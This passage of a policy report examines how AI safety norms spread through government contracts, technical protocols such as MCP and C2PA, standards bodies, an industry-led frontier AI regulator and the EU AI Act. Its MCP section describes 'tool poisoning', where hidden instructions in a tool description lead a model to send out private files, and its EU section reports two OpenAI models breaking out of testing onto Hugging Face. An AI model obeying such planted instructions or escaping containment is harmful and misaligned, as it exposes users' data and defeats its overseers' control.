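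The surveillance terms also began as a promise to follow existing law. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that bars the department from intentionally tracking or monitoring Americans, even with personal data bought commercially, and requires a separate agreement for its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA. The amendment covers the gap Amodei had described four days earlier. The word "intentionally" still leaves some room, because an agency could collect Americans' data while looking for something else.

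OpenAI argues that its limits are nevertheless easier to enforce than Anthropic's were, because it runs the model in the cloud with its own filters and has security-cleared staff involved. Anthropic had only a contract, and could not see what the department typed into Claude or block a forbidden request. If OpenAI's description is accurate, it has a better chance of noticing a violation. OpenAI also argues that autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its contract doesn't allow. But a model in a distant data centre could still pick the targets. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

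Google's contract is not public, but eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* relays the terms that The Information obtained. Under those terms, Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. During the talks, Woo, a reporter at The Information, wrote that Google had proposed additional limits.

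| Company | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (old terms) | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | Contract only |
| OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data | Not where law or policy requires human control | Contract, plus OpenAI's own filters and staff |
| Google | "Should not" happen without appropriate oversight | "Should not" happen without appropriate oversight | No veto; must adjust filters on request |
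| xAI | No published limit | No published limit | Unknown |

OpenAI has somewhat weaker wording but possibly better enforcement, while Google has similar wording and almost no enforcement. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that both companies say they hold the same two red lines. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised Google's version as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

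Company policy sometimes restricted military use more than the contracts did. Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. That month, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) described xAI as the only frontier developer bidding in the Pentagon's drone software contest, apart from OpenAI's limited role in translating voice commands.

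### What the refusal cost

Anthropic lost its federal business within days, as the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies cancelled or blocked Claude. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

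Anthropic told the California court that the full sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It had every reason to give a high estimate, and the March injunction prevented much of the damage. Still, the size of the possible loss explains why the sanctions were frightening. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, so a $2 billion loss would be twenty times that, and nearly all of it would come from customers who did not object to Anthropic's limits.

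The public reacted more favorably to Anthropic. On the weekend after the ban, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. This was good publicity, but the downloads were free and Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. Its business sales did not visibly suffer either, and by April it had passed OpenAI among the companies that Ramp tracks. There is no evidence of how many of those companies chose Anthropic because of the dispute. Businesses mostly buy Claude to write software, and many would probably have bought it anyway.

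The government still wanted Anthropic's models. In April, the NSA and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, the company's model with strong hacking skills, and the White House described talks with Amodei as productive. But the Pentagon continued to phase out Anthropic's models. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had nearly finished moving its classified work to other models.

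### A buyer with alternatives

Anthropic's position on the classified systems was about as strong as a supplier's can be. It had no competitor there when the dispute began, and a defence official admitted to Axios that the other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work. That lead gave Anthropic perhaps seven months, from the designation in March to the planned end of the move in October. The department still didn't accept the two limits, because it could use a worse model for a while and several companies were ready to supply one.

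A company that copies a safety practice usually hopes to win customers or avoid penalties, but copying Anthropic here would have brought the penalty. Fortune (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that accepted similar terms, and notes that Google could defend its deal by pointing to everyone else's and to the legal and business risks of refusing. In February, more than a hundred Google employees had asked for limits like Anthropic's on the military's use of Gemini. A much larger protest had ended Google's part in Project Maven in 2018, but this time management told staff it was proud to work with the military. This is poor evidence for Amodei's view that researchers can carry a practice from one company to another, at least when the customer is the government.

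Anthropic's stand probably had some influence on the wording. OpenAI's amendment on purchased data came within days of Amodei's statement, when many of OpenAI's own users were angry about the deal. OpenAI also asked the department to offer its terms to every developer, and said publicly that Anthropic did not deserve the designation. Without the dispute, the department might well have got the unqualified "all lawful uses" it had asked for. But the influence came from public argument rather than market share, and the resulting clause on weapons leaves the decision with the department.

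If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two limits, the department would have found it harder to punish a refusal. It would have had to accept the limits, force a company to comply or do without the best models. But each company had an obvious reason to sign before the others, and xAI had done so before Anthropic's deadline. A law would remove that incentive because it would bind the department whichever company it bought from. In April, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing one.

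## Technical protocols and standards bodies

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because each rival gained by accepting terms that Anthropic refused. But a company usually gains more from a technical standard when its rivals use it too. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, is the clearest case of competitors adopting something Anthropic started.

### A protocol that rivals wanted

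MCP is a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. A language model only produces text, so to look up a customer's order, it needs software that passes its request to the shop's database and brings back the answer. Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of assistant and tool. Under MCP, whoever runs the database sets up a small program, called a server, that lists the available actions and the details each one needs. The assistant shows the model this list, the model picks an action and fills in the details, and the server returns the result. Any assistant that follows the protocol can use any server.

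Connecting five assistants to 200 tools would take 1,000 pieces of software if every pairing needed its own connector. With a shared protocol, it would take 205, one for each assistant and each tool. Adding a sixth assistant would then take one more piece instead of 200.

OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025 and Google did so in April. Alibaba and Baidu also added it that April, although Anthropic sells nothing in China. By the end of the year, MCP had more than 10,000 public servers, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Set to Donate MCP to New Linux Foundation Agentic AI Foundation*. Its software kits had more than 97 million downloads a month, according to arthurdenture's *Anthropic Donates Model Context Protocol to Agentic AI Foundation Under Linux Foundation*. Automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so the number of developers is far smaller.

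When OpenAI adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic did not dominate the market. Even seven months later, OpenAI, the largest seller, had more than twice as many paying businesses as Anthropic in Ramp's data. Claude was popular with programmers, who write the connectors, and that probably helped MCP spread more than Anthropic's overall market share did.

GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* attributes the protocol's growth to its openness from the start and to a need that many developers shared. Under the rule B + R + P > C, the cost of adoption (C) was small because Anthropic gave the design away, and the benefit (B) was immediate because OpenAI's customers could use servers that others had already written. Every company that joined made the protocol more useful to the rest. A company that refused MCP would mostly have hurt itself, so nobody had to enforce adoption.

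One remaining reason to hesitate was that Anthropic might later change the Model Context Protocol to favour Claude. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes the foundation's purpose as providing a neutral organisation for such projects.

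A neutral foundation can still give some members more influence than others. The Stack reported that eight companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had each paid $350,000 for a say in the Agentic AI Foundation's strategy, its budget and the projects it accepts. The foundation has since announced 97 new members and a new chair, David Nalley, who works for Amazon. By giving up sole control of its most successful standard, Anthropic gave its rivals less reason to build a competing one.

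The first version of MCP had no standard way for a remote server to check who was connecting to it. A revision in March 2025 added one, based on the OAuth system that many websites use to grant limited access to an account, and another in June made it harder to reuse one server's credentials on a different server. Between these revisions, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated "tool poisoning", in which a malicious server hides instructions in the description of a tool. The model may follow those instructions, for example by sending out private files, while the user sees nothing unusual.

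The authorisation rules are also optional. In July 2025 another security company, Knostic, found nearly 1,900 MCP servers exposed on the internet and checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 listed their tools to anyone who asked. The MCP specification states that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, so developers have to enforce them. Companies adopted MCP's useful features within months, but many server operators left out the user protections. Still, a shared protocol is a good way to spread a safeguard once the protocol's maintainers make that safeguard compulsory, because a server that doesn't comply stops working with everyone's products.

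### Recording where a picture came from

The closest safety-related equivalent is C2PA, a format for recording how a picture, video or sound file was made. In 2021, Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops the format. None of the leading AI laboratories was a founder, but Google and OpenAI joined the coalition's steering committee in 2024, after the White House pledges on marking AI-made content.

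The format works like a tamper-evident label. When a program makes an image, it records what made the image and when, and calculates a fingerprint of the file. It then signs both with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody alters the image without adding to the record, the fingerprint no longer matches. But the record is usually stored inside the file, so taking a screenshot removes it, and many websites remove it when they compress an upload. An image with no record might therefore be a genuine photograph or a fake whose record was removed.

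Companies did well on this commitment when Wang and colleagues scored the White House pledges, but that study looked at whether developers had a marking method. Tests of what reaches the public have had worse results. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of them. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its C2PA record, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, in a notice in the description. That autumn the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made items on several large platforms, which correctly labelled about 30% of them.

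These tests are a year old and measure slightly different things, but they point to the same weakness. A provenance record is useful only if every company that handles the file cooperates. As an invented example, suppose 60% of generators attach a record, half of the records survive an upload, and platforms show half of those to viewers. Viewers would see the label on 15% of AI-made images (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5). Good behaviour by one leading developer therefore achieves little here, because even if OpenAI labels every video it makes, it still depends on TikTok or X to keep the label.

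The incentives also differ from those behind MCP. A developer gets some good press for attaching a provenance record, but hardly any customers will leave a platform that drops it. The record mostly benefits strangers who might otherwise believe a fake.

### How formal committees work

Companies created MCP and C2PA among themselves. The older route is through a standards body, an organisation that agrees technical or management standards, where countries generally hold the votes.

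The main international committee on AI standards is Subcommittee 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up in 2017 under their joint committee. Each participating country has one vote through its national standards body. Experts from companies, universities and governments write the drafts. An international standard passes if at least two thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists this subcommittee among the efforts the company takes part in.

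A dominant company can't outvote anyone under these rules. It can send more experts and better prepared drafts, which may matter more than the vote, but Chinese participants do the same, and China's vote counts as much as America's. The subcommittee's first chair worked for Huawei, while the American National Standards Institute ran its secretariat. The subcommittee is a better forum for agreeing on worldwide norms than any company's own publications.

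The best-known ISO/IEC standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation must write an AI policy, give named people responsibility, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct faults. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it omits. An independent auditor can certify the organisation. Amazon's cloud business announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic did so in January 2025.

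Market pressure can spread ISO/IEC 42001 because large buyers would rather accept a certificate than inspect each supplier. But the standard includes no test for whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and it sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop a release. A developer with careful paperwork could therefore be certified and still have weaker limits than those in Anthropic's or OpenAI's safety framework.

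European AI standards can carry legal weight. In 2023 the European Commission asked two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that companies can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Once the EU formally accepts a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to prove compliance some other way.

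The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures for the most delayed drafts, including permission to skip the final vote after a successful public consultation, and aimed to have the main texts ready by the end of 2026. The first of these texts, on quality management, went out for public comment also in October 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Most of these texts concern uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and they were never meant to determine when a frontier developer should withhold a model.

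Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the European committee's membership in January 2025. Of the 143 members it identified, 55% worked for companies or consultancies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google, and 9% represented civil society. The group is not neutral, and its 55% figure includes consultants as well as company staff, so big technology firms alone account for a smaller share. Still, the imbalance is easy to explain, because committee work takes years and is usually unpaid, which favours organisations that can spare a salaried expert.

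The American approach is less formal. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes drafts and collects public comments, and its staff write the final text. It released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. Both are voluntary. In January 2026 its AI centre, CAISI, asked for advice on developing AI agents securely (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). By then agents had been using MCP for more than a year.

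| Body | Who decides | Main result so far | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Subcommittee 42 | National standards bodies, one vote each | ISO/IEC 42001 | None, unless a buyer or a law requires it |
| CEN-CENELEC | European national standards bodies, with weighted votes | Drafts supporting the EU AI Act | The company must prove compliance another way |
| NIST | Agency staff, after public comment | AI Risk Management Framework | None directly |
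| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Guidance and information sharing | None directly |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided | None yet | Undecided |

If a committee had started writing a standard for testing frontier models when Anthropic published its first safety framework, it would only now be finishing, three years later, and the models the standard was written for would be long obsolete. The leading developers have therefore tried to write standards for frontier models themselves.

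### From a forum to a regulator

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members had the best records on the White House pledges, was the first attempt by leading AI developers to set shared safety norms. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in 2024. Its guidance covers subjects such as testing for biological risks, and in 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses and threats they find. The Forum does not license models or fine members that ignore its advice.

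This year's proposals go further. On 1 July OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an American-led international forum that would set accepted standards and assess risks impartially, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Two weeks later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test the most powerful models before release. The body would also be able to slow the industry if necessary, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). Hassabis expected most of its funding to come from industry, since it would have to hire first-rate researchers and pay for large amounts of computing.

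His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA is a private organisation, funded by its members, that writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. It has this power because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, and because American law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join, so an expelled broker loses its business. A body with the same structure but no legal backing could expel an AI company but could not stop it from releasing anything.

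Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing such a body before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to Hassabis's essay. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. So the talks began with a rival's proposal, made when Anthropic had the most business customers in Ramp's data. Anthropic's example may have made the idea more acceptable, but its market position does not explain who proposed it.

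The companies had wanted the government involved, but the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator and then let it stall. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays The Information's reporting, attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did any more. In September, OpenAI promised to build "a voluntary effort now, with or without government support".

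By 24 September the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a launch date of late 2026 or early 2027. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing promises, and certify auditors. 李 lists some of the people the working group had considered for leading roles, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as a scientific adviser, METR founder Beth Barnes. The group had not yet approached some of them.

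The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, which some members thought lacked the resources. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the authority's enforcement powers were also unsettled. In July, three policy experts had warned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the success of a FINRA-style regulator would depend on its design.

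### Who objects, and why

Zuckerberg reportedly telephoned President Trump about the proposed regulator (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*) and advised against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). According to an article on the Korean news site inews24 (정, 2026, *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다*), he accepts independent testing but thinks competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to build safe AI. He also doesn't want the whole industry to follow one pace and one set of rules. Liability is a reasonable answer for ordinary harms, but it works poorly for a catastrophe that would cost more than any company could pay.

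Huang objects to the alarm behind the proposals. He told a conference in September that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science" and irresponsible (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Nvidia sells the chips, so a slowdown would cost it sales. In July it had launched its own group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, to build open defensive tools. The group included more than 30 companies (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*), among them Microsoft, IBM and Dell (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*). Microsoft was also a founder of the Frontier Model Forum, but it was not one of the three companies planning the new authority.

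Elon Musk agreed with Amodei about the pace of development but, according to 정, was wary of letting large AI companies lead rule-making through a joint body. His company xAI competes with all three, and he is suing OpenAI. Smaller developers made the same complaint more bluntly. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety and asked whose interests the rules would protect. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, warned of regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the companies they are meant to govern.

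All of these critics would benefit from looser rules, and the three companies would benefit from writing the rules. 정 reports that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying, about twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, about three times as much. Companies that spend this way may still sincerely care about safety, but the spending makes it hard to take either side's motives on trust.

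The planned authority would set the benchmarks that decide which models need testing, and 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers would probably fall outside the first round. At first, it would mainly cover its three founders, which already had the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. That would reassure the public about the most capable models without raising anyone else's standards. Extending the tests to weaker competitors later would do more for safety, but it would also make Gomez's complaint more serious, because three market leaders would be setting entry conditions for companies that had no part in writing them. Seats for outsiders, which would not require Washington's involvement, and government supervision would together answer much of that complaint.

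### Standards beyond the United States

On 21 September OpenAI called for American-led international technical standards. According to Stan, it wanted Washington to lead on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI also said it would seek compatible ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. Twenty-one countries and the EU made a similar request on 22 September, calling for international oversight, and Altman spoke to the UN Security Council the next day. In October the British government's AI Security Institute offered, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), to work out best practice with developers, which could later feed into formal standards. It said it was not trying to impose requirements.

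Altman's July proposal included an incentive that the others lack. The forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". This resembles the claim that a dominant company can set global norms, except that a country would hold the dominant position, and anyone who wanted the best models would have to accept the safety standards attached to them. The offer is worth more to governments without a frontier developer than to China, whose open-weight models come close to the closed American ones on some tasks. Those models are also available to anyone who finds the forum's rules too strict.

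Chinese safety reporting has room to improve. Mills cites a Concordia AI finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release between July 2025 and June 2026. Chinese companies adopted MCP within months because it made their own products more useful, and they could adopt a shared format for safety reports without giving up much. They would have less reason to accept a common rule for delaying releases, because they would lose time in a race they are close to winning on price, in exchange for access to models they can nearly match.

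## The reach of EU AI rules beyond Europe

A standards body can ask American or Chinese developers to follow a common rule, but it can't make them. The European Union has more power over them because it controls access to about 450 million consumers. Its AI Act became law in 2024 and binds providers anywhere whose models reach users in the EU. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, objects that much of the burden falls on American companies, the EU's leading suppliers. Europe sells few frontier models, so its commercial influence comes from being a buyer, whereas Anthropic's argument relies on the influence of a seller.

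### Five conditions for the Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. In its de facto form, companies apply an EU rule everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. In its de jure form, other governments pass similar laws. The standard example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025), companies such as Apple and Google adopted the GDPR's standards worldwide, and California and Brazil drew on it for their own privacy laws.

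Bradford thinks the Brussels effect occurs under five conditions. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, the regulated activity must be unable to move out of the regulator's reach, and the product must be too costly to split by region. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied a version of this list to AI three months before ChatGPT appeared, when the Act was still a proposal. They expected both forms of the effect for parts of the Act, mainly its rules on "high-risk" systems such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They estimated that these systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. The proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models, but they thought developers might adapt those models anyway so that products built on them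 would meet EU requirements by default.

The EU market is large enough to keep the leading developers in it. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026, and finds that the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU. The rate has generally fallen, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model reached Europe late. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases there, about 26%.

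The EU's ability to enforce its rules is more uneven. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, with advice from a panel of 60 independent experts. National authorities enforce most of the rules on other AI systems, and many were not ready. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had given the Commission a contact point. The AI Office also depends on companies to tell it what their models do. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of testing and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

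The EU's rules are strict by international standards. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including harm from biological weapons, hacking and loss of control over the model. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, although California and New York have passed statutes on frontier models. Where a state already requires the same thing, the EU's rule adds little, and it is harder to tell which law a company is responding to.

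Bradford's condition about moving away distinguishes capital, which a bank can shift to escape a regulation, from consumers, who mostly stay where they are. The AI Act applies according to where the user is, so a developer cannot escape it by moving its laboratory from Paris to San Francisco. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought many European customers would keep buying if compliance made a product more expensive or worse. The condition holds least well for open-weight developers. A Chinese company that publishes its weights and earns little in Europe has little revenue to lose there, even if thousands of Europeans download the model.

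The cost of splitting the product matters most for AI models, and it varies from rule to rule. Let S be what a company would save each year by ignoring an EU rule outside Europe, and K the yearly cost of keeping a separate version for the rest of the world. It will split the product when S > K. The following figures are invented:

| EU rule | S: saving outside Europe | K: cost of a second version | Result |
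|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model for dangerous abilities | $0, since the EU requires the test anyway | $1 million | One version worldwide |
| Keep certain data out of training | $20 million | $300 million for another training run | One version worldwide |
| Refuse certain requests from users | $40 million in sales | $2 million for a regional setting | Europe gets its own version |

If this is right, the EU should have the most influence over testing and training, and much less over what a finished model will do for a user in Texas. Alex Engler reached a similar conclusion about older kinds of AI in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also written while the Act was a proposal. LinkedIn would struggle to run its job-matching algorithms differently in Europe because it connects users everywhere, but a firm that builds a separate hiring model for each client could follow the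 Act only for its European clients. Engler expected a notice telling website visitors that they are talking to a chatbot to spread worldwide, because adding it costs almost nothing.

A developer can also split the market by releasing a model later in Europe than in America, which requires no second version. Europeans waited 71 days to use Claude 3 Opus on Anthropic's website, though programmers could use it through the API immediately. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases it found in the EU and Britain to regulation, mainly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act against model developers.

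### What a regulator can do that a seller can't

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, access their models for testing and order changes. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also shut a model out of the EU. After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

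The Commission can apply one rule to every seller in the EU at once. A developer that skips a required safeguard can't legally win European customers from one that keeps it, which removes the main reason followers have to undercut a leader. A company with the largest market share has no comparable power. It can refuse to sell its own model, but the customer can then buy somebody else's, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic insisted on its two limits.

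The threat of exclusion from the EU market matters more than the size of the fine. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year worldwide, $8 billion of it in the EU. The largest fine would be $1.2 billion, which the company might treat as a cost of doing business, especially if it thought the Commission would rarely impose it. Losing the EU market would cost it $8 billion in revenue every year. If the company earned only $1 billion a year in the EU, leaving would cost it less per year than one maximum fine, and neither threat would give the Commission much leverage over it.

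The Commission's power also has limits. Recalling a model would hurt European businesses that had built products on it, so the threat is more believable against one developer whose rivals are still selling than against all the leading developers at once. The Commission also can't compel anyone to supply Europe. American export controls led Anthropic to pull its Fable model and the restricted-access version of Mythos earlier this year, and GovAI suggests that US security concerns may now obstruct European access more than EU regulation does. The Act mainly concerns models that a developer puts on the EU market, so the Commission has much less hold over a stronger model that a company uses only internally.

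### What applies now

The EU has delayed part of the AI Act through an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the law's final approval, gives the new dates for high-risk systems. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* explains the extra time for older general-purpose models.

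| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on the output of older AI generators; a ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent |
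| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into products |

The Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 but were delayed. Siegmann and Anderljung thought these rules were the most likely to spread, so nobody can properly test their main prediction before the end of 2027. The rules on frontier models, which they could discuss only as a possibility, stayed on schedule.

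The delay suggests that competition restrains regulators as well as companies. The Council presented the changes as a step towards a more competitive Europe. In 2025, Crum reported that the Commission was considering pausing the Act because of pressure from Washington and similar signals from European companies and politicians. The high-risk standards weren't ready either, so competition wasn't the only reason. Still, Anthropic had also cited its competitors when it withdrew its promise to pause, and the EU had the same worry despite its larger market.

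Enforcement against model developers has begun with requests for information. The AI Office sent the first formal ones on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the Office as very cooperative until then. The Office now expects developers to have written their documentation, appointed a European representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or met its requirements another way. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about how they manage risk.

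### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act states the duties of developers of general-purpose AI in broad terms. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while others must show this some other way. Because nobody knows which other ways the Commission would accept, *Audit Cards* (2025) describes the Code as binding in effect until the EU publishes formal standards.

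The Commission's first list of signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, released on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies (Kroet, 2025). Its April 2026 list had 28, and a later list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) has 21. Eight small companies, including Lawise and Virtuo Turing, are missing from the later list, and one new company joined. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are on both the April 2026 list and the later one. No Chinese developer is on either.

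Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, arguing that the rules stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. It still has to obey the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules went too far. Google signed the whole code but warned about the Act's side effects. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, which gave companies a practical reason to sign. The US government accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

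Changes that signatories made for people outside Europe are harder to find. The best example is Google's safety framework, which isn't limited to Europe and now covers the risk of AI manipulating people, a risk the Code also lists. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on what they disclose, notes the match. Google may have had its own reasons, but the overlap is what one would expect if a company kept a single framework for all its markets.

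The transparency index found that signatories scored 11.2 points more than other developers on average. It did not attribute the gap to the Code, which appeared halfway through the research, before any penalties applied. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. In June, *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of models for the German public sector, found almost no gap, with signatories' models averaging 27.6 for transparency and the others 26.3. Signatories did better on information about how to use a model, but worse on training data and computing power. This is probably partly because more of the other models were open-weight, and publishing the weights discloses a good deal by itself. Neither study compares the same company before and after it signed, which would be a fairer test.

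One EU requirement benefits readers everywhere: developers must publish a summary of the data used to train a general-purpose model. In August, the Dublin-based AI Accountability Lab assessed these summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most earned a C for transparency and between a C and a D for usefulness. None listed the specific websites the company had copied, though the official template asks for them. OpenAI had published a summary for its GPT-5.6 Luna model but not for the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, which may not need its own if Luna is the base model for both. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which the lab found a summary.

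The EU has created a worldwide disclosure practice among the main Western developers, but the disclosures are rather poor and the practice has barely reached Chinese developers. The summaries were due a year before the Commission could punish developers for omitting them. The AI Office's letters may lead to better summaries, which would be stronger evidence of regulatory power than the signatures.

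### What the 47% figure measures

Supporters of the Brussels effect can cite a 2026 finding from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which analysed AI disclosures from 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the companies that cited the AI Act, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that American companies were the largest national group among these, at 35%.

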